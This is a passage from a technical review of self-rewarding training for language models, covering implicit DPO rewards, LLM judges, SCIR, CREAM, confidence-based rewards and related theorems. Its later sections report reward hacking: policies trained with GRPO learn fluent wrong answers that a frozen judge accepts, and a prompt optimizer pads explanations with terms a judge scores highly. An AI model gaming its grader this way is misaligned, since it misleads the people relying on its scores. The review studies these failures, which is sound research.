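If a is 0.5, this equals 0.5 for any b, so an implicit reward with 90% accuracy would still disagree with a guessing judge on half of all pairs. Zhou and colleagues found that their judge was close to guessing, scoring about 50% on RewardBench when built on Mistral 7B and about 60% when built on the Instruct version. They excluded ties from this count, so ties can't explain the low scores. The implicit reward was more accurate in both cases, which fits its better training results.

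On every pair where the two signals disagree, one of them must be wrong. With disagreement at 50%, their error rates must add up to at least 50%, so their average accuracy can't exceed 75%, even if their mistakes are related. A developer can't tell which signal is worse from the disagreement rate alone and needs trusted labels, such as those in RewardBench.

The result for pairs the model had already trained on is harder to interpret. The judge from the previous round had labelled those pairs, and DPO had then trained the policy to match the labels. Zhou and colleagues argue that the implicit reward should therefore reproduce the old labels closely. If so, the disagreement is between the old judge and the new one, and they suggest that the new judge may have improved. But if the old judge had been reliable, a better one would have kept most of its labels. A change in half of them suggests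 that at least one of the two judges was mostly guessing. Alternatively, two passes of DPO at a low learning rate may not have made the implicit reward match its training labels, especially because the score also includes the effect of supervised fine-tuning. Counting how often the implicit reward matched the old labels would show which explanation is right.

### Training the two scores to agree

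Zhou and colleagues' method, Self-Consistent Internal Rewards (SCIR), uses both signals. In each round, the model writes four answers to a prompt, and the researchers choose two at random without labelling them. At every training step, the current model estimates the probability that the first answer is better in two ways. One estimate, p, applies the Bradley-Terry formula to the implicit rewards. The other, q, is the judge's probability, averaged over two judge prompts and both answer orders.

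A consistency loss then pulls the two probabilities towards each other:

$$\begin{aligned}\mathcal{L}_{\text{cons}} = {} & \mathbf{1}[p \text{ is confident}]\,\big(\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \bar p) + H(q)\big) \\ & + \mathbf{1}[q \text{ is confident}]\,\big(\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \bar q) + H(p)\big)\end{aligned}$$

A signal counts as confident when it gives either answer a probability above 0.7. The bar marks a value that the step treats as a fixed target. H is entropy, which is largest when the two answers have equal probability, and the entropy terms keep the signals from reaching agreement by both settling at 0.5. If the implicit reward gives the first answer 0.9 and the judge gives it 0.6, only the implicit reward is confident, so only the judge's probability moves towards the other. If both signals are confident but disagree, both probabilities move towards each other.

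The loss does more than make the two numbers match. Written out, the entropy cancels part of the KL term:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \bar p) + H(q) = -q\log \bar p - (1-q)\log(1-\bar p)$$

With the target fixed at 0.9, the loss is 0.98 when the judge's probability is 0.6, 0.33 when it is 0.9 and 0.11 when it is 1. The loss keeps falling after the judge matches the implicit reward, so it trains the judge towards complete certainty in whichever answer the implicit reward favours, and vice versa. If that answer is the worse one, training increases confidence in the mistake.

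The full objective combines this loss with a filter:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbf{1}[\text{both signals choose the same answer}]\;\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{cons}}$$

DPO therefore trains only on pairs where the signals currently agree. The filter can exclude a pair early in a round and include it later if the model's scores change.

After three rounds of SCIR, Mistral 7B's length-controlled win rate had risen from 10.81% to 24.92%, compared with 14.15% for implicit labels alone and 15.91% for the outside reward model. Mistral 7B Instruct's rose from 22.06% to 35.02%. SCIR also led on MT-Bench, scored by GPT-4o, with 6.18 against 5.91 for implicit labels and 5.55 for judge labels. None of the methods changed results on general knowledge or school mathematics much.

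SCIR had several advantages over the baselines apart from combining the signals. Its judge compared pairs of answers under four prompts, while the baseline judge graded answers one at a time with a single prompt. SCIR also refreshed its labels at every step and used a length correction, in the last round for Mistral 7B and from the second round for the Instruct model. The baselines had the advantage of training on the best and worst of four answers, while SCIR trained on random pairs.

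Zhou and colleagues estimated the effect of each part by repeating the last round without it.

| Last round for Mistral 7B | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point, after two full rounds | 18.49 | 1,753 |
| Full method | 24.92 | 1,941 |
| Without the consistency loss | 22.69 | 1,949 |
| Without the filtered DPO loss | 22.43 | 1,936 |
| Without multiple judge prompts | 23.84 | 2,039 |
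| Without the length correction | 23.44 | 2,083 |
| Without the adaptive reference model | 23.58 | 1,939 |

With the adaptive reference model, the DPO loss uses either the base model or the previous round's model, whichever sets the harder target for the pair. Removing any one part lowered the score by 1.1 to 2.5 points, while the round as a whole raised it by 6.4. The length correction can't explain SCIR's lead, because SCIR had already reached 18.49% after two rounds without it, compared with 12.52% for implicit labels alone.

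The model still improved without the filtered DPO loss because the consistency loss has some of the same effect. When the judge is confident, the second half of the consistency loss pushes the implicit reward towards the judge's choice. Because the implicit reward is a difference in log-probabilities, this makes the judge's preferred answer more probable relative to the other, much as a DPO step would.

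All the ablations started from a model that had already gone through two rounds of the complete method, so its signals had been trained to agree. The ablations therefore can't show how well the filter would work if the consistency loss were never used. That would be the cleanest test of whether agreement between two signals that weren't trained to agree identifies better labels.

### When agreement is evidence of a correct label

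Agreement between two signals is informative if they tend to make different mistakes. The examples below are invented. Their figures are percentages of all pairs, except in the last column, which gives the share of correct labels among the pairs where the signals agree.

| Judge correct | Implicit reward correct | Both wrong | Signals agree | Agreed labels correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 70 | 15 | 50 | 70 |
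| 60 | 70 | 12 | 54 | 78 |
| 70 | 70 | 9 | 58 | 84 |
| 70 | 70 | 25 | 90 | 72 |

In every row except the last, the two signals make mistakes independently. If the judge guesses at random, keeping only the pairs where the signals agree discards half the data and leaves the labels exactly as accurate as the implicit reward alone. When both signals are 70% accurate, agreement raises accuracy to 84%. In the last row, the signals are just as accurate individually but make most of their mistakes on the same pairs, so they agree far more often and agreement raises accuracy far less.

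On RewardBench, Zhou and colleagues found that labels on which both signals agreed were more accurate than either signal alone, even in the run without consistency training. So the judge's labels can't have been purely random. They may have been better than chance on some kinds of question and worse on others, which would average out to 50% accuracy.

The two signals may fail differently, because the sensitivity to wording described in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* affects a judge less directly, and the judge's order bias has no counterpart in the implicit reward. But both signals come from the same weights and were shaped by much of the same training text, and both tend to favour long answers. When two answers differ greatly in length, the signals may agree only because both favour the longer one. The filter would then keep the pairs that teach the model to write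 longer answers. SCIR's answers did grow from 953 to 1,753 characters in the two rounds before the length correction began.

A shared tendency can make agreement look much stronger than it is. *TokenRatio* (2026) compares the verdicts of two larger judges, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3 70B, on 1,180 answers that each competed with a reference answer. The judges agreed 90% of the time. Both usually chose the same side, however, so unrelated verdicts with the same tendencies would have matched about 85% of the time. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement two judges fill:

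$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{agreement expected by chance}}{1 - \text{agreement expected by chance}}$$

It came to only 0.35. For the two signals inside Mistral 7B, where chance agreement is about 50%, kappa was close to zero.

Training the signals to agree weakens the evidence further, because the agreement no longer comes from two separate assessments. The consistency loss could move a model from the third row of the table towards the last one. Ou and colleagues take the same risk when they reward verdicts for matching the model's overall ranking. Zhou and colleagues have evidence against this outcome. SCIR's agreed labels were more accurate on RewardBench than ordinary self-rewarding labels, and for the Instruct model their accuracy rose from round to round while the ordinary method's fell. RewardBench's labels come from outside the loop, so agreement between the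 signals couldn't have raised this accuracy by itself.

That test leaves a gap because the model didn't train on the RewardBench pairs. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) points out that filtering verdicts changes which sampled pairs reach the DPO update, and that agreement on a fixed dataset doesn't measure this effect. A filter could keep accurately labeled easy pairs and discard close pairs that the model might learn more from. Human labels on a sample of kept and discarded pairs from SCIR's own rounds would show whether this happened.

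### How accurate the labels have to be

Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, varied the accuracy of judge labels and kept the rest of the training loop the same. They worked mainly with Llama 3.1 8B on safety questions, where the model labels each of its own answers as acceptable or not. GPT-5 evaluated both the labels and the quality of the final answers. At the start, the model's labels matched GPT-5's on 84.8% of its answers, and GPT-5 approved 89.9% of those answers. The researchers then lowered the match rate by flipping some of the correct labels.

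| Labels matching GPT-5 at the start (%) | Change in approved answers after three rounds (points) |
|---|---|
| 84.8 (unchanged) | +2.3 |
| 80.6 | +0.3 |
| about 76 | −6.1 |
| 72.1 | −13.3 |
| 17.0 | −78.3 |

Correcting some of the wrong labels instead raised the share of approved answers to 95.6%. Self-training stopped helping at around 80% agreement, and below that it did harm even though most labels were still correct.

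Part of the harm came from using the updated model as the next judge. In a control run, Zhu and colleagues kept the original judge throughout. Both runs started from 72.1% agreement, and answer quality dropped by the same amount in the first round of each. By the third round, it had fallen another 12.8 points with the changing judge and 0.1 points with the frozen one. Updating the scorer made label errors much more damaging here, although advocates present such updating as an advantage of self-scoring.

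The 80% figure is not a general threshold. It shifted when Zhu and colleagues used Llama 3.2 3B, and a model that already gives acceptable answers 90% of the time has much more room to get worse than to improve. DICE improved Zephyr in general chat even though its labels matched GPT-4o's on only about 70% of pairs, and Mistral 7B's performance barely changed when Zhou and colleagues used a judge that was close to guessing. Still, Zhu and colleagues' experiment shows that labels can be mostly right and make a model worse.

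### Stronger and newer models

The main comparisons used models that are now two or three years old, and the implicit reward may have beaten the judge partly because those models were weak judges. No one seems to have repeated these comparisons directly on a 2026 model yet, though newer work addresses parts of the question.

Judge labels can do much better with a stronger model and a better format. Ou and colleagues raised Qwen3 8B's length-controlled win rate by 7.5 points with pairwise judgments, though they used reinforcement learning instead of DPO and did not test implicit labels. *ConsistRM* (2026) trains Qwen3 models of 4 and 8 billion parameters as judges, with consistency as the training signal and without human annotations. These judges outperformed the same models fine-tuned on HelpSteer3, a preference dataset. This supports the idea that consistency can improve a judge, but the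 method leaves out the implicit reward, so it doesn't test SCIR's combination.

The available results on newer models are less encouraging for the implicit reward. *RMGAP* (2026) tests how well reward models handle diverse preferences. The implicit reward of Tulu 3 8B averaged 55.4, while four explicit reward models of 7 or 8 billion parameters averaged between 61.9 and 70.0. Implicit rewards tend to do better on their own model's answers, so this score may understate how well Tulu 3 would label its own training pairs.

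SPA's gains were also smaller on stronger models. Compared with DPO on the seed labels alone, it raised the length-controlled win rate from 24.17% to 25.03% for Llama 3 8B Instruct and from 27.70% to 28.77% for the 14-billion-parameter Phi-3. Llama's raw win rate rose by more than 9 points, so most of that increase probably came from longer answers. Their developers had already instruction-tuned both models, which may have left less for 2,000 seed labels to add. Kim and colleagues did not run the judge baseline on either model, so it is unclear which signal would have labelled the models' answers better.

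## What repeated training on a self-supplied reward can add

One or two rounds of training on self-supplied labels often improve a model, and then the gains stop or reverse. Sceptics expect this pattern because all three signals come from the model's existing weights and can't supply a fact that those weights don't contain. If a model usually names Sydney as the capital of Australia, its own score will probably favour "Sydney", and training on that score will make the mistake more common.

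The data-processing inequality makes the objection precise. Let W be the facts in question, M the model before self-training and M′ the model afterwards. If training uses only M's own answers and scores, plus random sampling, then

$$I(W; M') \le I(W; M)$$

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Prompts are a partial exception because a developer who chooses them adds outside information about which questions matter, but not about the answers.

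Huang and colleagues accept the inequality but argue that self-training solves a computational problem. The number 8,051 determines its prime factors, 83 and 97, so writing them down adds no information, but it saves the work of factoring. Similarly, a model's weights may determine a good answer that the model rarely generates, which researchers call hidden knowledge. Training can make that answer easy to sample.

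Both sides can be right about the same model. Suppose a model answers each of seven questions correctly 60% of the time. On each of three others, it is correct 30% of the time and gives one particular wrong answer the other 70%. Its average accuracy on a single attempt is 51%. If training makes it always give its most common answer, it gets the seven questions right every time and the three others wrong every time, so its accuracy rises to 70%. But the average chance that ten attempts at a question include a correct answer falls from 99% to 70%.

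### One round of training for each signal

The formula for the optimal policy shows how the three signals differ. For a round that rewards answers with r and penalises drift from the current policy π with weight β, the ideal result is

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y\mid x) \propto \pi(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Putting in each signal gives

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{likelihood, } r = \log\pi: &\quad \pi_{\text{new}} \propto \pi^{1+1/\beta}, \text{ which is } \pi^2 \text{ when } \beta = 1 \\
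\text{implicit reward, } r = \beta\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}: &\quad \pi_{\text{new}} \propto \frac{\pi^2}{\pi_{\text{ref}}} \\
\text{judge's score, } r = s: &\quad \pi_{\text{new}} \propto \pi\, e^{s/\beta}
\end{aligned}$$

The result of training on the implicit reward doesn't depend on β, provided that scoring and training use the same value. The result of training on the judge's score s doesn't simplify, because no formula gives s from π or π from s. The same weights produce both, but the model computes s in a separate pass with a different prompt.

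Suppose a prompt has three possible answers. The judge in this example grades them 3, 4 and 5, and β is 1.

| | First answer | Second answer | Third answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Current policy | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| After a round on likelihood | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.11 |
| After a round on the implicit reward | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.19 |
| After a round on the judge's grades | 0.13 | 0.37 | 0.50 |

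Training on likelihood moves probability from the third answer to the first two and leaves those two tied. It cannot change the order of the answers, because squaring keeps larger probabilities larger. Training on the implicit reward continues the change that preference training began. Preference training lowered the first answer's probability from 0.50 to 0.40 and raised the second's from 0.30 to 0.40, and the implicit reward moves them further, to 0.30 and 0.51. In this example, only the judge makes the policy's rarest answer its most common one, which could help or harm the policy a great deal, depending on whether the grades are right. The implicit reward could do the same only for an answer whose probability preference training had already raised by a larger factor than the others'.

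Each round of training on likelihood doubles the exponent, so after three rounds the policy is proportional to π⁸ and the third answer's probability is 0.2%. The exponent grows much faster with a smaller β, and β = 0.1 gives π¹¹ after a single round.

With the implicit reward, the effect of repeated training depends on the reference model. Chen and colleagues score each round against the previous round's model, so the ideal update repeats the same change in log-probability each round. A second round would give (0.22, 0.61, 0.17). If the score always used the original reference model while the penalty used the latest policy, the total change would double each round, and the second round would give (0.15, 0.70, 0.15).

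The first of these patterns has a surprising consequence. If the original preference training reached its optimum for some reward r, then π is proportional to π_ref e^{r/β}, and one self-labelled round gives

$$\frac{\pi^2}{\pi_{\text{ref}}} \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{2r/\beta}$$

In theory, a developer could get the same policy without the extra round by halving β when training on the original preference data. The extra round only strengthens the existing preferences, including any mistakes in them.

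Real training departs from this ideal. DPO on the best and worst of several samples uses the order of the two rewards but not their size, and training stops after a fixed number of steps. Chen and colleagues' comparison with further training on the original pairs suggested that new samples also matter in practice. The formula therefore describes where the preferences come from better than it predicts how large the gain will be.

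### What the convergence theorem proves

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* contains a theorem about many rounds of such training. The reward in round t is log π_t(y | x), the current policy's summed log-likelihood, and each round uses n new examples. The theorem assumes that:

- the model class contains the exact optimum of each round's objective;
- every model in the sequence gives its own likeliest answer a probability of at least c on every prompt;
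- the log-probability of that answer exceeds the runner-up's by at least γ;
- β is at most of the order of 1/√n.

Let F be the share of prompts on which the final model, after T rounds, gives its own likeliest answer a probability of 1 − δ or less. For any δ between 0 and 1, the following bound on F holds with high probability, leaving out logarithmic factors:

$$F \;\lesssim\; \frac{A + B_T}{\gamma\,\delta\,\sqrt n}, \qquad A = c^{-1/2}, \qquad B_T = \kappa_0^{1/2}\,\big(1+\sqrt{nc}\big)^{-(T-1)/2}$$

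Here κ₀ is the coverage coefficient of the starting model, the average of 1 divided by the probability of its most likely answer. The value of A doesn't depend on the number of rounds, but B_T shrinks exponentially with it, which the paper presents as the reason self-rewarding can overcome a poor start. A companion result gives a worst case in which the share of prompts where a single round must fail is at least on the order of √(κ₀ log|Π| / n), where |Π| is the number of models in the class.

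The theorem does not show that the favourite answer is correct. A model that replied "yes" to every question with complete confidence would satisfy it.

Extra rounds can also at most halve the bound. Because c is the lowest confidence on any prompt in any round, including the start, κ₀ can't exceed 1/c, so the term that shrinks is never larger than the term that stays. The actual improvement could be greater, but this theorem doesn't prove that it is.

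The bound is uninformative for long answers at realistic sample sizes. If the likeliest answer to some prompt has a log-probability of −30, like answer A in the earlier example, c is at most about one in ten trillion. The right side then stays above 1 until each round has around ten trillion examples, even if γ and δ are both 1. The condition on β is also demanding. The paper writes the penalty weight as 1/β in one equation and as β in its loss. With β as the weight, 10,000 examples require a β of around 0.01, and a single ideal round would raise the policy's probabilities to roughly the 101st power.

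The theorem does not cover judge-based loops because its proof relies on the policy's most likely answer getting the highest reward, and a judge can give its top grade to an answer the policy rarely writes. The paper cites the early gains and later plateau in Yuan and colleagues' judge-based loop as consistent with the theory, but many kinds of training level off. The theorem would apply more directly to a judge whose grades followed the answers' likelihood, but such a judge would add little beyond the likelihood itself.

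### Measuring the generation-verification gap

Whether a judge adds anything is a question for experiments. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned the generation-verification gap into a number that researchers can measure before any training takes place:

$$\text{gap} = J\big(\pi \text{ after filtering by its own scores}\big) - J(\pi)$$

J is the share of answers that are correct. If 40% of a model's answers are correct, and 55% of those that pass its own check are correct, the gap is 15 points. The gap measures the quality of the check separately from side effects of training. In one experiment, 7- and 14-billion-parameter models improved by more than the gap after a round of training, because fine-tuning also taught them the answer format the test required.

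The researchers sampled 128 answers per question from base models in the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, released by 2024. The models checked the answers in several ways, such as giving a grade with reasons or a probability for the word "Correct". On mathematics, the smallest models had gaps of zero or below with most methods, though Qwen2 0.5B reached 3.4 points with one method. With reasoned grades, the gap as a share of the remaining errors grew steadily with pretraining compute.

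The type of task mattered as much as the size of the model. The table gives Qwen2's accuracy and gap in percentage points on trivia questions and four-by-four sudoku puzzles. The trivia gaps come from keeping the answers with the highest probability of "Correct".

| Model | Trivia accuracy | Trivia gap | Sudoku accuracy | Sudoku gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | 13.9 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2 7B | 29.1 | 0.8 | 2.1 | −0.1 |
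| Qwen2 72B | 41.5 | 0.3 | 8.8 | 17.0 |

The trivia results support the sceptics. A model that hasn't learned who won an election can't recognise the right name either, and even the largest model gained almost nothing from checking. *The Future of Facts* (2026) examines this factual version of the gap. The sudoku results support the reply, but only for the largest model, whose accuracy nearly tripled when it discarded answers that failed its own check. The smaller models couldn't check a filled grid well enough to benefit, even though the task is easy in principle.

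Song and colleagues then trained four Qwen1.5 models, from 7 to 72 billion parameters, on answers to school mathematics problems that each model had checked itself. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, and larger models didn't take noticeably longer. When the 7-billion-parameter model used the probability of "Correct" instead of a reasoned verdict, the gap was nearly gone after one round.

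The 7-billion-parameter model's answers became less varied at the same time. Its chance of solving a problem within a few attempts rose with each round, but its chance of solving it within many attempts fell, as in the ten-question example above. Song and colleagues suggest that the model failed to identify rare correct answers and converged on common wrong ones.

Different checks caught different errors. For Qwen2 72B, three methods used separately gave gaps of 2.1 to 2.5 points, and keeping only the answers that passed all three raised the gap to 3.7 points. Combining checks makes the signal last longer, but it still runs out.

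### Where confidence rewards peak and collapse

In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report the longest published training curves for likelihood-type rewards. They rewarded models for self-certainty, low entropy at each token, or high average log-probability. They trained with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same prompt. Each step used 128 mathematics problems with eight solutions each, and the reward was calculated without reference to the correct answers.

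The table shows the percentage of MATH-500 problems solved during training.

| Model | Reward | Start | Step 20 | Step 40 | Step 60 | Step 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | Self-certainty | 52.4 | 58.3 | 52.6 | 49.6 | 45.4 |
| | Low entropy | 52.4 | 54.0 | collapsed | | |
| | Log-probability | 52.4 | collapsed | | | |
| Qwen3 1.7B | Self-certainty | 58.7 | 62.1 | 57.1 | 56.3 | 53.2 |
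| | Low entropy | 58.7 | 72.0 | 74.8 | 72.2 | 70.2 |
| | Log-probability | 58.7 | 68.3 | 68.3 | 70.4 | 66.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | Self-certainty | 59.1 | 57.1 | 52.2 | 51.8 | 52.2 |
| | Low entropy | 59.1 | 72.2 | 72.3 | 79.8 | 78.8 |
| | Log-probability | 59.1 | 62.1 | 62.9 | 61.3 | 57.9 |
| Qwen2.5 Math 1.5B | Self-certainty | 53.2 | 63.0 | 64.6 | 65.6 | 67.0 |
| | Low entropy | 53.2 | 66.8 | 68.0 | 70.0 | 67.2 |
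| | Log-probability | 53.2 | 61.9 | 63.7 | 65.5 | 66.5 |
| Qwen2.5 3B Instruct | Self-certainty | 63.6 | 62.1 | 59.1 | 53.4 | 49.6 |
| | Low entropy | 63.6 | 61.9 | 52.4 | collapsed | |
| | Log-probability | 63.6 | 57.9 | 53.4 | 49.4 | collapsed |

A collapse here means extremely large gradients and a sudden drop in answer length. Zhang and colleagues report that scores usually peak around step 20, when the model has seen about a third of the 7,500 training problems, but the results in the table vary more. Self-certainty left all four general models below their starting scores by step 80, two of them after an early peak, and the instruction-tuned model got worse under every reward. But the low-entropy reward left both Qwen3 models well above their starting scores at step 80, and the mathematics model kept most of its gains.

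The Qwen3 models did get worse on a harder test. With the low-entropy reward, Qwen3 4B's score on AIME 2025, a set of competition problems, rose from 50.0% to 61.5% at step 20, then fell to 30.8% at step 80. Each problem is worth almost 4 points, so individual changes are noisy, but at step 80 the model solved eight fewer problems than at its peak and five fewer than at the start.

Much of the early improvement came from presentation. Zhang and colleagues broke down Qwen2.5 3B's answers to 496 MATH-500 problems by correctness and format.

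| Step | Correct and in the right format | Correct in any format |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 291 |
| 20 | 288 | 289 |
| 40 | 261 | 261 |

By step 20, the model solved no more problems than before, but it nearly always put its answer in the place the test checked. By step 40, it solved 30 fewer. The paper prints 235 as the last total, but that is the number of wrong answers, and the paper's separate counts add up to 261.

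One algebra problem shows both the early improvement and the later decline. Before training, Qwen3 1.7B found the correct remainder, −13x + 3, but kept rechecking it until it reached the output limit. After 40 steps with the low-entropy reward, it solved the problem briefly and correctly. After 80 steps, it added the terms wrongly and gave −5x + 3 without checking. Zhang and colleagues call the repeated rechecking underconfidence and the unchecked error overconfidence. Words such as "but", "wait" and "check" became rarer during training, which fits this account but doesn't prove that losing them caused the errors.

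They also investigated why instruction-tuned models didn't benefit. They averaged the weights of a base model and its instruction-tuned version to create intermediate models, then trained these with self-certainty as the reward. Models with a starting entropy of 0.49 or more improved, while those at 0.44 or less barely did. Concentrating probability further does little for a model that already puts most of it on a few answers, as most chat models do.

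Researchers have kept looking for better internal rewards since these results came out in June 2025. *Verifier-Free RL for LLMs via Intrinsic Gradient-Norm Reward* (2026) derives a reward from the size of the model's gradients, and *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) applies internal feedback selectively.

### Training against a judge

A judge can also fail through reward hacking, in which the policy learns to write wrong answers that the judge accepts. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) measured how quickly this happens by training small Qwen2.5 models with GRPO on school mathematics. The frozen judges were given the problem and the solution but not the correct answer. All the judges were separate models from the policy, but the closest case to self-judging used an instruction-tuned judge of the same family and size as the larger policy.

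The table gives results for the 1.5-billion-parameter policy on 200 held-out problems, in percent.

| Source of the reward | Accuracy at start | Accuracy at step 150 | Accepted at start | Accepted at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B judge | 61 | 43 | 78 | 99 |
| Llama 3.2 3B judge | 61 | 44 | 65 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5 3B judge | 61 | 59 | 69 | 90 |
| Qwen2.5 7B judge | 61 | 61 | 66 | 78 |
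| Correct answers, no judge | 61 | 65 | | |

With the same-sized judge, the policy became less accurate while the judge accepted almost everything it wrote. The larger Qwen judges prevented most of the damage but produced no lasting gain. Training on correct answers raised accuracy by 5.4 points in a separate check on 500 problems, so the training method could improve this policy. The 0.5-billion-parameter policy showed no detectable gain even with correct answers, so its flat results are weaker evidence against judges.

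Wang tracked the share of wrong answers that each judge accepted. With the same-sized judge, that share rose 30% of the way from its starting value to 100% in about 17 steps, or roughly 1,100 solutions. The same rise took about 22 steps with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge and about 45 with the 7-billion-parameter one. The wrong answers were often fluent and nearly right. The largest judge accepted one in which the policy correctly worked out 5, 8 and 28 pictures but gave their sum as 31 instead of 41.

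Part of the experiment also supports the argument that training makes knowledge easier to sample. After 50 steps with the 3-billion-parameter judge, the accuracy of randomly sampled answers rose by 23 points, but the accuracy of greedy decoding rose by only 3.5 points, which could be chance. The policy had learned to give, when sampled, the answers it already gave under greedy decoding, which is useful only to developers who sample.

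### Checking consistency across rounds

*CREAM* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024) tries to make self-training more stable by giving less weight to labels on which successive models disagree. In each round, the model writes five answers to each prompt, and the current and previous models each rank them by implicit reward. The consistency rate C is the share of answer pairs that the two models put in the same order, averaged over all prompts. In the first round, the previous model is the reference, which would score every answer zero, so its ranking uses the likelihood it assigns to each answer instead.

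Training then uses each pair of best and worst answers twice, once as labelled and once reversed:

$$\mathcal{L} = C\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\text{best over worst}) + (1-C)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\text{worst over best})$$

Ordinary DPO always favors a wider gap between the two implicit rewards, whereas this loss is lowest at a gap of log(C / (1 − C)). That lowest-loss gap is smaller when the two models agree less. It is about 2.4 when C is 0.92, about 1.0 when C is 0.73 and 0 when C is 0.5.

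The table shows average accuracy, in percent, on five benchmarks of reasoning and school mathematics. The outside labels came from a separate reward model with help from the benchmarks' answer keys.

| Labels | Llama 3, start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Llama 2, start | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit reward | 80.2 | 81.0 | 80.7 | 49.4 | 48.0 | 40.1 |
| Implicit reward with CREAM | 80.2 | 81.7 | 83.4 | 49.4 | 48.8 | 50.5 |
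| Outside labels | 80.2 | 83.1 | 82.1 | 49.4 | 58.9 | 59.4 |

For Llama 2, the correction turned a loss of 9 points into a gain of about 1, while outside labels added 10. Consistency prevented the loss but couldn't supply information the weaker model lacked. By the second round, Llama 3 did better with CREAM than with outside labels, which suggests that the stronger model had more hidden knowledge. Most of the training prompts came from the same benchmarks' training sets, so the models also practiced the types of questions they were tested on.

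With a fixed value of C, chosen by search, Llama 3 reached 81.3% and Llama 2 reached 50.0% after two rounds. Softening the labels by a fixed amount therefore produced much of the benefit, and measuring consistency added the rest.

Without the correction, the first-round and second-round Llama 3 models ordered only 46% of pairs the same way, slightly worse than chance. With it, the figure was 92%. This increase is partly automatic, because a gentler update changes the model, and therefore its rankings, less. The accuracy of the rankings is better evidence that the correction helps. Wang and colleagues found that CREAM ranked answers more accurately than the uncorrected loop, although its accuracy never exceeded 70%.

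### Replay, frozen judges and outside checks

Chen and colleagues report no continued improvement beyond three rounds of DICE, which they name as a limitation. Their main safeguard is to replay original preference pairs, and of the five mixtures they tried with Zephyr, an even split between old and new pairs worked best. But the replayed pairs come from data the model had already used in its first round of DPO, so they reinforce old preferences without adding new ones.

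Freezing the judge prevents a different failure, in which a damaged model becomes the next round's judge. In Zhu and colleagues' control run with a frozen judge, answer quality almost stopped falling after the first round. Wang also froze the judges, but the policies still learned to exploit them. These results are compatible because three rounds of training on labelled samples put less pressure on a judge than reinforcement learning that optimizes the judge's score at every step. Song and colleagues also found that a fixed verifier became less useful as the model writing the answers got stronger, because the remaining errors were harder to spot. A frozen judge is therefore better suited to a few rounds of training than to many.

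A small amount of outside information can prevent much of the damage. If a developer had tested Qwen2.5 3B on problems with known answers every 20 steps during the self-certainty run, they could have kept the model that scored 58.3% instead of the one that scored 45.4%. Choosing one of five saved models provides at most 2.3 bits of information, far less than a set of labels. The test set has to be large enough, though, because with 200 problems, as in Wang's experiment, the standard error is about 3.5 points, and a slow decline can go unnoticed for several checks.

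Developers also have to keep the cases used for checking separate from those used for tuning. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a system that improved an agent's prompts according to a judge's verdicts. The system began wrapping every explanation in stock phrases full of terms the judge scored highly, which raised the score without improving the content. The judge had matched human labels on 80% of the 15 cases used to tune it, but on 51.9% of the full set of 54.

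Another approach keeps an outside reward throughout training and uses self-judgment to refine it. In *StraTA* (2026), an agent judges which of its own steps went wrong, and these judgments add a small reward to the one for completing the task. The judgments' accuracy, as assessed independently by GPT-5.5, rose from 72.6% to 90.1% after 50 training steps. The outcome of each task provides new information from outside the model, so the data-processing inequality no longer limits what the loop can learn. The self-judgments only have to help the agent work out which of its steps mattered.
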